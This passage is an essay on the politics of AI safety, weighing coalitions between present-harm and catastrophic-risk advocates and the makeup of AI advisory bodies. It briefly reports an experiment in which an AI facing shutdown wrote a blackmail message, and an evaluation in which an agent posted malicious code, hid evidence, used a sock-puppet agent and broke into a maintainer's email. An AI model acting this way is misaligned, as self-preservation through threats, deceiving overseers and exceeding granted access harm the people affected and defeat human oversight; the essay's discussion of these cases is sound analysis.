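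Müller and Spielkamp think the two perspectives remain at odds, however they are worded, because "one framework is designed to override the other". They mean the expected-value calculations that many longtermists use, which multiply the size of an outcome by its probability. Suppose that a discriminatory system is certain to harm 100 million people, that AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction, and that every victim counts equally. If only the 8 billion people now alive count, the expected number of extinction victims is 80 million, slightly fewer than discrimination would harm. If a trillion future people who would never be born also count, the figure rises to about 10 billion, a hundred times the number harmed by discrimination. With a large enough estimate of the future population, the risk of extinction could outweigh any present harm.

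Müller and Spielkamp also object that the calculation leaves out rights. On a rights-based view, a government may not violate some people's rights just because others would benefit more. Counting victims would allow such violations whenever the benefit to others was large enough.

This is a strong argument against sharing a decision procedure with strict longtermists. It is weaker against the catastrophic-risk agenda as a whole, because the override in the example comes from counting future people, not from fear of extinction. Someone who expects dangerous AI within ten years can support the agenda for the sake of people already alive. Reserving part of a budget for each agenda, or treating certain rights as fixed limits, would also keep every decision from depending on one calculation. Müller and Spielkamp accept that future people matter but object to the calculations longtermists build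 on that claim.

The terms don't always favour the catastrophic-risk camp, either. Albergotti reported that by early 2024 the American government's AI Safety Institute had a mandate ranging from nuclear weapons to privacy and workforce skills. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about extinction for more than a decade, suspected researchers on AI bias of broadening the word "safety" to stop efforts to prevent extinction. Each camp had members who thought the other was taking over the word. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) proposes resolving this by judging every effort to prevent AI harm on its merits, whether it concerns bias or runaway systems. But the camps would still have to agree on how to weigh those merits, and the stronger camp could have more influence over that too.

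### What AI companies gain

Gebru and colleagues argued in 2023 that talk of "powerful digital minds" advertises AI systems by exaggerating what they can do, and shifts responsibility from the companies to the software. Bender made a similar argument to the BBC in May 2026, in remarks quoted in Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). She said companies' warnings about their own products were part of a pattern of "unsubstantiated claims of power" and drew attention away from environmental damage and the exploitation of workers.

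Müller and Spielkamp also argue that a company can warn of extinction without putting its current business at risk, whereas a lawsuit over discrimination costs it money now. They reason that the company loses nothing by warning if superintelligence stays under human control, and that profits no longer matter if it escapes and people die out.

That argument explains how companies may gain from a vague fear of powerful AI, but they stand to lose from remedies as strict as those proposed. A ban on training larger models would stop a company from building its next product, and even the pause letter's shorter moratorium would have delayed it. In April 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel on extinction risk with Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, and complained that governments had neither paused AI development nor agreed a treaty. The pause letter also called for liability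 for harm that AI causes, which would help put responsibility on the builders, as Gebru and colleagues want.

The companies' motives also don't settle whether the risk is real, which Häggström calls perhaps the more crucial issue. Meredith Whittaker, a critic of the industry, has called existential risk from AI a "ghost story". Häggström concedes that if she is right, there is a strong case for spending the money elsewhere. But a company can profit from fear of a real danger, so its interest in spreading the story doesn't show that she is right.

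There are statistics on house fires, however, and none on extinction. Müller and Spielkamp point out that forecasts of advanced AI rest on experts' personal judgements, not repeated trials. Outsiders therefore have less to check an estimate against, so an expert's financial interest should count for more here than in fire safety. That interest is a reason to discount industry figures and to ask people with no stake in the companies, but it can't justify setting the probability at zero. Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) reach a similar position in *AI and the falling sky*. They warn that technology leaders have a conflict of interest when they lead debates on AI ethics, but they still want people to take existential risk seriously alongside other ethical concerns.

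### Whether catastrophic risk is only hype

Maréchal objects more strongly. She said that colleagues in progressive non-profits often tell her to "make common cause" with people focused on existential risk, because they think the same policies would address both discrimination and existential risk. She answered that this is impossible, "because the X-risk thing is made up". In her view, no policy can reduce a danger that doesn't exist, so civil rights advocates who claimed otherwise would have to invent a benefit.

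They would not have to claim it, though. In an incompletely theorized agreement, each side gives its own reasons, so a civil rights group could support security rules for AI companies because they protect people's private data, and leave arguing about extinction to its allies. Maréchal could still object that working with those allies makes their warnings about extinction more respectable. That is a drawback to weigh against what the rules would achieve.

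Her claim that the risk is made up is harder to defend than it was in 2023. Häggström's case for taking it seriously has three premises: that it is possible to build a machine far better than people at the skills that matter for taking over the world, that developers could do so in the not-too-distant future, and that unless they take great care, the machine may have goals that conflict with human welfare.

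Progress up to 2026 is mainly evidence about how soon such a machine might arrive. On Sanders's panel, the AI researcher David Krueger said leading companies were using AI to write almost all of their code. Hanna called this "bullshit" and asked for evidence. Anthropic, one of those companies, says its model Claude writes most of the company's code. On SWE-bench, a test in which models fix real software problems, the best score rose from about 2% in late 2023 to 93.9% in spring 2026. Hanna and Bender objected that models may have seen the answers in training, and that success on a test may not carry over to real work. Both are fair objections to a single benchmark, but they don't explain how a model could write most of a working company's code.

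Progress in skills such as writing code doesn't show that a future AI system could seize power or what goals it would have. Tegmark described an experiment in which an AI system was told it would be shut down, found evidence of an executive's affair in company email, and wrote a blackmail message. Bender replied that the researchers had been writing interactive fiction with a chatbot. She is right that they staged the scenario, so the experiment can't show how often AI systems would attempt blackmail in ordinary use.

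But Bender also described AI agents as "synthetic text extruding machines" that people have connected to other software, so that they take random actions in the world. On that description, an agent with access to an email account could send a real threat without having a mind or wanting anything. Denying that machines think doesn't show that agents are harmless, but it does support Bender's view that the people who connect them should answer for the results.

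Bender and DAIR's Hanna have not moved much since 2023. Bender still denies in her encyclopedia article that "AI" names a coherent set of technologies, and on the podcast they treat Sanders's interest in extinction as a blunder. The AI Now Institute also rejects what it calls unsubstantiated extinction claims, but it engages more with technical safety. In April 2025 its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, published a report on the national security risks of weakened AI safety frameworks. In October 2026, when AI systems' rogue behaviour was in the news, another of its scientists, Boyan Milanov, blamed companies for failing to follow standard cybersecurity protocols. Two weeks later Khlaaf said established risk assessment methods were the proper way to deal with real safety concerns. An engineer who fears loss of control could agree with both of them about the protocols.

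Even more surprisingly, advocates focused on present harms and people who fear extinction could support the same ban on AGI. In the abstract of their paper, Gebru and Torres argue that nobody can properly test AGI for safety. Engineers can test a bridge because they know what load it must carry, but AGI has no comparable specification. They also fault researchers for not seriously asking whether anyone should build such a system. Many people who fear extinction think that nobody should, at least for now. They worry that the project might succeed and lead to extinction, while advocates focused on present harms could support a ban because the project is undefined and discriminatory.

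Bender and Hanna nevertheless scorned Sanders's call for a pause. Part of their complaint was about attention. Hanna said that SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risk that the governor vetoed in 2024, had shut out policy on discrimination, labour and data transparency. That can't be wholly right, because in the same session California enacted AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to publish information about their training data.

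### Open-weight models and market concentration

A disagreement over open-weight models shows how a shared policy can unintentionally favour one goal over another. A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds. Once a developer publishes them, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model, alter it and remove its safeguards. The developer can't see what people do with their copies or take them back.

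Tokson, Arbel and Lin argued that regulating one kind of AI risk helps with others. In their view, rules on immediate harms could have the benefit of deterring open-source development. People who fear mass-casualty misuse may well agree, since fewer people would have access to powerful models. But those who worry about the power of a few large companies, as Gebru and colleagues do, could see the same effect as a harm. Bender argues in an encyclopedia article that AI gives power first to the companies that control data and computing infrastructure.

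Liability, which appears on several of the published lists, can have this effect without mentioning open models. Suppose two developers have identical models, and a new law makes each developer pay for any damage its users cause. Without safeguards, users of either model would cause $100 million of damage a year. The first developer sells access through its own website, where it prevents nine-tenths of the damage, so it pays $10 million. The second publishes the weights, can't block anything, and pays $100 million while earning nothing from the downloads. It will probably stop publishing. The law may well reduce both discrimination and catastrophic misuse, so a synergy mapping that covers only those harms would include it as a synergy. But users who could have run the second model themselves would have to buy access from a company.

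The present-harm agenda doesn't clearly favour open models, however. Gebru and colleagues also worried about the spread of synthetic media. If someone uses a downloaded image model to make fake nude pictures of a classmate, no service provider can suspend that person's account. Liability for publishing such a model might be the only pressure on its developer. The catastrophic-risk agenda doesn't clearly oppose open models either, since a small group that controlled the most powerful AI might use it to seize political power. Some supporters of each agenda therefore disagree with others on their own side about open weights.

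Publishing weights also spreads only some of the industry's power. A hospital that downloads a model no longer depends on the developer's prices or continued service, but it still needs chips to run the model and could not train a rival. Bender's article cites an estimate of $57 billion for global investment in data centres in 2024, which gives an idea of the spending needed to compete at the largest scale. Competition law could address this remaining power more directly, for example by stopping a cloud company from favouring its own models. Amba Kak, co-executive director of AI Now, has criticised the consolidation of power among technology monopolies. An advocate who shares that concern could support both antitrust action and limits on the most dangerous open models.

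If the coalition passed the limits first and fell apart before passing the competition rules, the large companies would face fewer open competitors and no new rules. A single bill could avoid this by combining both measures and exempting open models below a set level of dangerous capability from the stricter liability. The two camps would then have to agree on the level. If they set it low, most open developers would face the full cost of misuse, and if they set it high, people could still download more dangerous models.

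## The objection from advocates focused on catastrophic risk

Some supporters of the catastrophic-risk agenda also distrust a broad coalition, because they expect to be its weaker partner. Unions and environmental groups have far more members than the groups that campaign against extinction, so a joint bill might keep its clauses on jobs and electricity prices and lose the one on superintelligence. For someone who thinks humanity's survival depends on that clause, the rest of the bill would not make up for losing it.

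This dilution argument combines four claims. Adding a second cause makes the first look like ordinary politics. Partners who care about jobs, the environment or the power of technology companies will steer the coalition's demands toward their own concerns. Rules aimed at present harms may do nothing about loss of control. And if time is short, waiting for an ally may do more harm than the ally's help can offset.

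### The astronomer's second cause

*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, opens with a thought experiment. An astronomer finds that an asteroid is as likely as not to strike Earth in 2035. She goes on television, testifies to Congress and sets up an institute to deflect it, but she also posts constantly about zoning reform. Her views on zoning may be correct, but people who read them will wonder how real the threat can be if she has attention to spare, and they will start to treat the asteroid as another political cause.

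According to the essay, safety advocates need to engage in politics, because nobody can regulate some of the world's richest companies without it. It distinguishes "load-bearing" politics, such as licensing, treaties and controls on computing power, from "hobby politics", such as opinions on immigration, the Middle East or housing in San Francisco. When advocates voice a hobby opinion, the whole movement loses the goodwill of some people who disagree. The essay's cautionary example is climate change. Everyone has an interest in a habitable planet, but fossil-fuel companies spent decades presenting the issue as left-wing, and activists made this easier by taking positions on many other subjects. The essay therefore recommends that safety organisations take no position on other issues and recruit champions in both parties, and that their best-known figures keep other causes to themselves.

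None of these hobby causes concerns harm from AI, and the argument is weaker against causes that do. If the astronomer also wanted telescopes to look for smaller rocks that could flatten a single town, nobody would doubt that she believed in the asteroid. Likewise, an advocate who warns of loss of control and also opposes wrongful arrests based on facial recognition is still talking about AI. Opposing those arrests could lose the advocate some support among politicians who are tough on crime, but it wouldn't suggest that the warning about loss of control was insincere.

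One commenter on the essay thought that safety-minded people had harmed their own cause by being "allergic to the left". Because they lacked the left's suspicion of commercial motives, many had taken jobs at AI companies, which then raced each other. The commenter did not think the left's focus on present harms was a reason to refuse an alliance. The essayist answered that much of the left regards AI as a scam that doesn't work, so an alliance would tie the movement to people who reject its basic premise. The movement would also need Republicans, who hold the White House until at least January 2029. Some of them, such as Senators Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn, were already worried about AI.

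The description of the left fits Bender and Hanna fairly well, but not Bernie Sanders, who has warned in the Senate of extinction. Another commenter doubted the climate lesson, pointing out that almost half of prospective voters for Reform UK, a right-wing British party, support climate action.

### Who steers the demands

In *Unbundling the AI Safety Pitch* (2025), Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace who studies the politics of AI, argued that safety organisations should form a wider range of alliances. He thought the organisations had grown too alike because they shared a few funders and recruited from the same places. When some of them campaigned hard for SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed, nearly all of them faced a backlash.

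He proposed that different groups work on different risks. A group that wants to work with unions has to sound sceptical of technology, and that could lead security officials, who are wary of left-wing attempts to slow AI down, to rule it out. Two groups could each pursue one of these alliances, as long as they were truly independent and willing to disagree in public.

By September 2025, some advocates wanted to build one large popular movement. Leicht opposed this in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*. The arguments about loss of control are complicated, so he expected organisers to recruit people through worries about jobs, inequality, the environment and technology companies. These worries are easier to turn into demands, and they could take over the movement, leaving it with what he called an "everything bagel" of populist commitments.

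Leicht gave two reasons why the original aim would be hard to defend. The first is that its policies have to change as the technology does. A movement formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4 would have had an unworkable demand two years later, but members who joined for that demand might see a new one as a betrayal. The second is that its successes are invisible. Road safety campaigners can move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone can count the deaths, but nobody can observe a fall in the risk of extinction.

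He also feared that an organised movement would discredit existing support. Politicians pay attention to a few thousand callers because they take the callers' views as a sign of what many other voters think. If politicians learned that safety funders had organised calls, they might dismiss the spontaneous ones too.

Leicht preferred narrow groups that speak for a real constituency, such as artists or workers. His model was Encode, the youth organisation that had joined the Future of Life Institute's letter on current and future harms and had since worked on laws against child sexual abuse material. So he objects to a single mass movement under the name of AI safety, but he would welcome help from people mainly concerned with a present harm.

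In March 2026, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill that tested this argument. It would ban data centre construction until Congress passed laws to make AI "safe and effective", share its economic gains and stop it from raising electricity prices. Leicht, in *Press Play To Continue* (2026), predicted that safety advocates would lose out when priorities were traded off in any such pause, because their partners had bigger lobbies and more voters. Safety advocates might get a halt to construction without limits on what companies do internally, or without a treaty that binds other countries.

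Losing the treaty could make the bill worse than no bill for these advocates. If only the United States stopped, chips, money and researchers would move abroad, and development would resume in countries where American voters had no influence. Climate activists can accept a weak law because any cut in emissions helps a little, but a partial pause may provide less than a proportionate share of the benefit of a full one.

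*AI populism's safety problem* (2026), an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, found early signs of what Leicht feared. It called safety concerns "a very junior partner" in the anti-AI coalition. Sanders spoke at length about the danger of extinction when he announced the bill. Ocasio-Cortez also used the word "existential", but about deepfakes, immigration enforcement and electricity costs. A commenter on *Contra Leicht on AI pauses*, a reply to Leicht, pointed out that the bill did include a ban on exporting advanced AI chips to countries without laws against existential risks. That is weak evidence against Leicht's prediction, because the bill had almost no chance of passing and its sponsors could include every partner's clause without giving anything up. They would have to choose between clauses only once they needed moderate votes.

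*Contra Leicht on AI pauses* argued that an anti-AI movement was growing whatever safety advocates did, so they should join it and steer it. Leicht agreed that the movement would come anyway, but thought that safety advocates could damage their own position by joining it without gaining enough influence to fix its policies. The reply called it odd to think that people worried about extinction could popularise a pause but have no say in its design. This is not so odd, because a small partner can supply a slogan and some experts and still be unable to hold up a popular bill for years while diplomats negotiate a treaty.

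Leicht doesn't share the alarm of the people he is advising. He thinks AI development is going better than anyone could reasonably have expected, because several private companies compete, democracies control most of the supply chain, and the shortage of chips limits the pace. He would begin with transparency rules, then build up independent audits, and then fix whatever problems the audits revealed. *Contra Leicht on AI pauses* objects that this leaves out what to do if an audit shows that only a global pause would be safe.

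### Rules that miss loss of control

A coalition could keep all its promises and still pass laws that barely affect the catastrophic-risk agenda. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the standard method of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers, described a case that shows why. Field (2026) reported in *'Sock puppets'* that the UK AI Security Institute gave an agent based on Anthropic's model Claude a difficult task during a safety evaluation. The agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When a human maintainer obstructed it, the agent hid the evidence, created a second agent that posed as an ordinary user and vouched for the code, and broke into the maintainer's email.

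Human oversight, one of the three measures on the Center for AI Safety's list, works differently here than it does for a biased loan decision. A loan officer can catch a biased decision because the software does nothing to conceal it, but the maintainer faced a fake user and a false explanation. A law requiring human oversight would have helped little if it only required a person to approve each action. It might have helped more if it were designed for a system that misleads its overseer and required records the agent couldn't alter.

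A rule can also reduce a present harm without making loss of control less likely. Suppose a law stops a company from releasing a model that produces convincing deepfakes. The public is safer, but the company can still run the model on its own computers, where it might help to build its successor. Leicht warned that confining advanced models to internal use could look like a victory for safety but be counterproductive.

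Albergotti raised an administrative version of this worry in 2024. The US workplace safety agency protects workers from physical harm, and few people would want it to police discrimination, retrain the unemployed and cut carbon emissions as well. In Albergotti's view, officials who guard against bioweapons likewise shouldn't have to check whether image generators depict enough ethnic diversity. But this is an argument for separate agencies, and a coalition could ask for both agencies.

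### When time is short

Christiano told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" and a meaningful risk within six to 12 months. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports that he had long expected AI to advance fairly gradually and to be made safe, which makes his warning harder to dismiss as habitual pessimism. It is still one expert's judgement, and he was speaking about the danger, not about how to build a coalition.

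Popular movements usually need longer than three years. Joseph Miller, who leads the campaign group PauseAI in Britain, takes hope from the British abolitionists, who changed public opinion quickly. But Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* (2025) notes that the act banning the slave trade came two decades after they founded their committee in 1787, and that full abolition took about three more decades.

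Whether a delay is worth it depends on the odds of winning without allies. Suppose there is a 30% chance of an AI takeover, spread evenly over the next three years, and a strict law would remove whatever risk remained on the day it passed. Safety advocates campaigning alone would have a 20% chance of passing the law after one year. By then 20 percentage points of risk would remain, so campaigning alone would remove 4 points on average. The table compares this with two coalitions and also shows the results if the same 30% is spread over 15 years.

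| Campaign | Chance of passing the law | Years needed | Points removed, danger spread over 3 years | Points removed, danger spread over 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 20% | 1 | 4 | 5.6 |
| Coalition | 50% | 2 | 5 | 13 |
| Slower coalition | 50% | 2.5 | 2.5 | 12.5 |

With 15 years available, either coalition is more than twice as good as campaigning alone. With three years, the coalition is still better, but an extra six months makes it worse than campaigning alone. Weakening the law has the same effect. If the allies agreed to a two-year law that removed only half of the remaining risk, it would be worth 2.5 points.

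The figures are invented, and the result depends most on the chance that safety advocates could win alone. If that chance were only 2%, their own campaign would remove 0.4 points, less than even the slow, diluted coalition would. Short timelines are therefore an argument against allies only for people who think they could win without them. *Contra Leicht on AI pauses* draws the opposite conclusion from the same urgency. It argues that advocates have already wasted three years on weak measures, and that a crude slowdown from a data centre ban would be acceptable.

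### Alliances built on a shared word

A coalition can also grow because its members misunderstand each other. Critch (2023), in *Consciousness as a conflationary alliance term for intrinsically valued internal experiences*, named such a coalition a "conflationary alliance". He had asked about 30 people, mostly academics, what they meant by "consciousness", and pressed them to describe the process in detail. He recalled 17 different answers, including awareness of one's own thoughts, the sense that life has a purpose, and simply being awake. Nearly everyone valued what they had described, so they could all agree that conscious beings matter. When he told people about the other answers, over 80% seemed surprised.

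The more meanings people attach to a word, the more of them can support it. Trying to define the word then threatens the alliance of supporters, because some would discover that they had joined for something else. They may resist a definition on purpose or out of habit. Critch relied on memory and took few notes, so his numbers are rough, but the mechanism doesn't depend on them.

Critch suggested that "safety" might be another such word, though he didn't argue the case. *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, by a long-standing member of the community worried about extinction, describes the adoption of "AI safety" around 2015 as an effort to make that concern respectable by adding problems such as stopping self-driving cars from crashing. On this account, the catastrophic-risk camp itself widened the term, years before Yudkowsky suspected bias researchers of doing so.

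Members of a conflationary alliance agree on a word but may want different rules, whereas the legislators in Sunstein's incompletely theorized agreement agree on an exact rule, such as a ban on building near a nest, and know that they have different reasons for it. Suppose three people march behind a banner that reads "Pause AI". One wants to stop a data centre next to a school, another wants to stop companies from training larger models, and the third wants to stop film studios from replacing writers. If the studios sign a contract with the writers, the third person stops marching. The person who wants limits on training has gained nothing, and a reporter who counted the marchers would have overestimated support for those limits.

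PauseAI's American branch tries to avoid this by requiring members to agree with its policy. Felix de Simone, its organising director, told Transformer that people can join for any reason if they agree with the group's proposed solutions. This is close to Sunstein's method, but it also makes the policy hard to change, which is the problem Leicht saw in movements. Critch offers another remedy in *Conflationary Alliances*, his introduction to a series of posts on the subject. He tries to build such an alliance only if he is willing to say openly that its members mean different things by the word they share.

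### The case for a mass movement

Many people who fear extinction from AI think the bigger danger is having too few allies. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) described a protest in San Francisco that March against the AI race. The protesters, mostly white men, numbered between a few dozen and a couple of hundred, and few passers-by would have understood their signs. In a 2025 poll, existential risk came last among the public's worries about AI in every demographic group.

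Alex McCoy, who works on left-wing coalitions at the advocacy group Humans First, argued that safety advocates could never match the industry's money and influence without allied constituencies. Congress would legislate on AI in any case, McCoy said, and whoever brought organised voters would shape the result. Concerns about jobs, surveillance and data centres could also lead people to worry about the larger danger. McCoy argued that these issues had one cause, a small group of investors and executives gathering unchecked power. People who already object to that may need little persuading that the same executives shouldn't build a machine nobody can control.

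Research on public opinion supports the first half of this argument. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) found little strong evidence that prominent warnings about AI had raised public interest in regulating it, and argued that direct appeals to existential risk may not be a viable way to engage people. In March 2026 the Social Change Lab, a group that studies protest movements, reported a randomised trial in which 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harm scored 100, job loss 58 and human extinction 14, the lowest of any harm tested.

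The trial showed which harms move people to act, but not whether people who act on one harm will later support rules on another. A resident who blocks a data centre may never think about AI again. Britain's Online Safety Act shows that a law, at least, can be extended from one harm to another. Campaigners pressed for it after the death of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old who had seen large amounts of material about self-harm on social media, and the government has since moved to bring AI chatbots under it. But the act passed in 2023, six years after Russell's death, which is twice the period in Christiano's warning.

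Successful movements do not hold together automatically either. Cathy Rogers of the Social Change Lab told Transformer that the climate movement's mix of groups works because they agree on one overall goal, to slow and reverse warming. Screenwriters on strike, neighbours of a data centre and researchers who fear superintelligence have no such goal, and Rogers wondered whether they could find one.

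The strategy also has drawbacks. John Sherman, a former television producer, wants safety advocates to "run full speed ahead" towards people worried about their children or a local data centre. The Center for AI Safety hired Sherman to engage the public and parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced of him saying that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. Sherman said he regretted the language. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and reports linked the man police arrested to PauseAI's public chat forum. PauseAI condemned the attack. Transformer concluded that angry people need an organised political outlet, which could be true even if, as Leicht's argument implies, opponents will use such episodes against every safety group.

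There is little direct evidence about coalitions, because safety organisations have seldom built them. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, found that almost no major safety organisation had worked on coalitions or activism. Akshyae Singh, who runs a programme for people making videos about AI safety, complained to Transformer that the field rarely tries anything without firm proof that it will work. Organisations would have to try building coalitions to get that proof.

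### Where the two objections meet

Critics on both sides expect the stronger partner to write the joint agenda, but each side thinks the other is stronger. Müller and Spielkamp point to Open Philanthropy's spending on AI safety research. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) also cites OpenAI's grants for research on controlling superhuman systems and a British project on the same problem funded by governments, companies and philanthropists. Leicht instead looks at lobbies and voters, where labour and environmental groups are far ahead.

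Money and voters are different kinds of strength, so both sides may be right. Money pays for researchers and policy staff, who matter most when officials work out technical rules with little public attention. Voters matter most when a bill is popular and an election is close. The two sides also worry about different partners. Advocates such as Maréchal worry about well-funded effective altruists, while Leicht worries about mass constituencies. An organisation with five staff who help people wrongly accused by facial recognition belongs to neither group, and could have less money than the first and fewer voters behind it than the second.

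Both sides also fear for their reputations. Maréchal doesn't want to lend credibility to warnings she thinks are made up, and the LessWrong essayist doesn't want to join people who think AI is a scam. They disagree about the fact of whether AI could escape human control, and a carefully worded agreement can't make both of them right.

Critics focused on present harms expect that an alliance would let talk of extinction crowd out discrimination and labour abuse in public debate, while critics focused on catastrophic risk expect that talk of jobs and electricity bills would crowd out extinction. When Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez announced their joint bill, Sanders spoke at length about human extinction and Ocasio-Cortez didn't, so each side could find some support for its fear.

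## Who gets appointed to advise, and whose expertise counts

Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez could put both sets of concerns into one bill because a bill can always include another clause, but an advisory body has a fixed number of seats. If a government gives the last seat to a virologist, it can't also give that seat to a civil rights lawyer, even if both candidates support every policy on the published lists.

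The government could enlarge the body, but then each member would have less influence. In a two-hour meeting, each member of a 12-person board can speak for ten minutes. That falls to two minutes on a board of 60, and to about 41 seconds on a board of 174, the size of one the European Union (EU) set up in 2026. Seats are also hard to win. Guterres said in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that the United Nations (UN) had chosen the 40 members of its new scientific panel on AI from more than 2,600 candidates, or more than 65 for each seat.

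Selection criteria can settle much of an advisory body's agenda before it meets. Suppose a ministry advertises for experts in testing the most capable AI models. Someone who studies discrimination in hiring will probably not apply. At the first meeting, the members suggest topics they know how to study, so hiring doesn't come up, even though nobody has voted against discussing it or acted in bad faith.

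### Bletchley Park and the Homeland Security board

The British government's AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, led to an early public dispute over who should take part. The government had announced that the summit would focus on misuse of the most capable models and on loss of control. Two days before it opened, more than 100 organisations and individuals, including the Trades Union Congress, sent an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. They objected to a closed-door event preoccupied with remote existential risks, and said that the workers and communities most affected by AI had been marginalised. Their examples included people fired by an algorithm or unfairly profiled by a lender.

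The summit's guest list only partly supports the letter. It included the AI Now Institute, the Algorithmic Justice League and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which all work on present harms, alongside the Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute, but it included no trade union. The letter's criticism of the summit's subject is better supported, because an expert on workplace surveillance who attended would have spent most of the time discussing frontier models.

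The summit also led to an international scientific report on AI safety, which Yoshua Bengio chaired. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, the network analysis by Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller, says that landmark reports of this sort have largely neglected bias and fairness. This overstates the neglect, since the January 2025 edition of Bengio's report has a section on bias, though it gives far more space to other risks.

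Five months after the summit, the US Department of Homeland Security appointed an AI Safety and Security Board to advise it on AI in critical infrastructure, such as power grids and airports. Of its 22 members, 13 ran companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, Delta Air Lines and the oil producer Occidental. Three were public officials and one was an academic. The other five came from civil rights groups, think tanks and non-profits that work mostly on present harms. Maya Wiley, for example, led the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights.

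No board member came from a non-profit devoted to catastrophic risk, although the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. The board, which had "safety" in its name, therefore represented the present-harm camp more than the catastrophic-risk camp, and business much more than either. In January 2025 the incoming administration ended the memberships of all the department's advisory committees, including this one.

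### Counting the newer panels

In June 2026 the European Commission appointed two bodies to advise it on the EU's AI Act: a scientific panel of 60 individual experts and an advisory forum with 174 members. The UN's panel of 40 took office earlier that year. In October President Trump announced a task force on AI in the United States.

A member counts toward an agenda if their official biography, a past or present employer, or their main published work is devoted to it. Everyone else goes in the last column, including people whose work fits both agendas equally well. The UN row is based only on the short biographies that the UN publishes.

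| Body | Members counted | Catastrophic risk | Present harms | Both, neither or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Homeland Security board (2024) | 22 | 0 | 5 | 17 |
| EU scientific panel (2026) | 60 | at least 10 | at least 4 | at most 46 |
| UN scientific panel (2026) | 40 | 1 | 6 | 33 |
| US task force (2026) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Each camp can point to an advisory body in the table that supports its complaint, which is a reason to distrust general claims that one side controls the advice governments get. The last column has the largest number in every row, and most of the people it counts are company heads, officials, or computer scientists who work on neither agenda in particular.

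The ten on the EU panel work or have worked at organisations founded to study extreme risks or to test AI systems for dangerous behaviour. They are Bengio of LawZero, Mantas Mazeika of the Center for AI Safety, Marius Hobbhahn and Charlotte Stix of Apollo Research, Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, Hjalmar Wijk of METR, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, Cassidy Nelson of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who used to run Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The four on the other side are Judith Simon, a philosopher who works on the ethics of information technology; Céline Castets-Renard, a law professor who studies accountability for AI; Walter Quattrociocchi, who studies misinformation; and Raja Chatila, a roboticist who has long worked on the ethics of autonomous machines. Both figures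 are minimums, because it is often hard to tell from an engineer's job title which harms worry them.

Two of the ten could just as well count for both agendas. Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed using incompletely theorized agreements to bring the camps together. The members nominated Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair. He and Stephen Cave co-wrote the 2019 paper about bridging the two debates, so his employer is a poor guide to how he would chair a meeting.

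The imbalance on the panel follows from its job. According to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), the panel concentrates on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, and on their systemic risks. The Commission lists eight areas of expertise among the panel's members, including the evaluation of models' capabilities, cyberattacks, companies' own cybersecurity and the measurement of computing power. Discrimination, employment and policing are not on the list, though it does include "misuse", which could cover deepfakes. The law would have allowed a different mix, since its criteria admit people with scientific, technical or socio-technical knowledge, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. Socio-technical researchers study AI together with the people and institutions that use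 it.

The European Commission's *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* (2025) also required applicants to have a doctorate or equivalent experience. This is a normal requirement for scientists, but it would have ruled out Angela Lipps, who knows better than most people what happens after a false match.

The European Commission's call (2025) required candidates to be independent of AI companies and to disclose any interest, including those of close relatives, that might reasonably seem to compromise them. This prevents a repeat of the Homeland Security board but still allows people from non-profits that rely on donors whom present-harm advocates distrust. Anyone can check the declarations for such ties.

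On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting on incidents in which people had lost control of models, whether humans can still monitor what models are doing, and AI systems that improve themselves. These are central concerns of the catastrophic-risk agenda. The Center for AI Safety had responded to Mazeika's appointment by saying that the panel's mandate sat "squarely within" the center's own objective. The panel's membership is one possible explanation for the meeting, but AI agents had also been misbehaving in public for months, and a panel without catastrophic-risk specialists might have wanted to discuss that too.

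The Commission gave the advisory forum broader questions and broader representation. The EU's Fundamental Rights Agency, its cybersecurity agency and three standards bodies are permanent members. The law (reproduced at ai-act-law.eu) requires a balance between commercial and non-commercial interests but doesn't mention a balance between agendas.

In *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026), ECNL, a group that defends civil society and has a seat on the forum, objects that only 36 of the 174 members represent organisations registered as non-profits. It describes this as a fifth of the seats for rights and the public interest. Academics are non-commercial too, so the figure can't show by itself that the Commission broke the balance rule. It also doesn't distinguish charities that worry about rogue AI from digital rights groups.

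ECNL's complaint about timing is harder to answer. The Commission took nine months after applications closed to choose the forum's members. In the first half of 2026, it was working on guidelines for prohibited and high-risk uses of AI, which matter a great deal to the present-harm agenda, but the forum did not yet exist to comment on them. The members held their second meeting on 16 November. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that they elected two co-chairs there, Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe to represent non-commercial views and someone from a Portuguese analytics company to represent commercial views.

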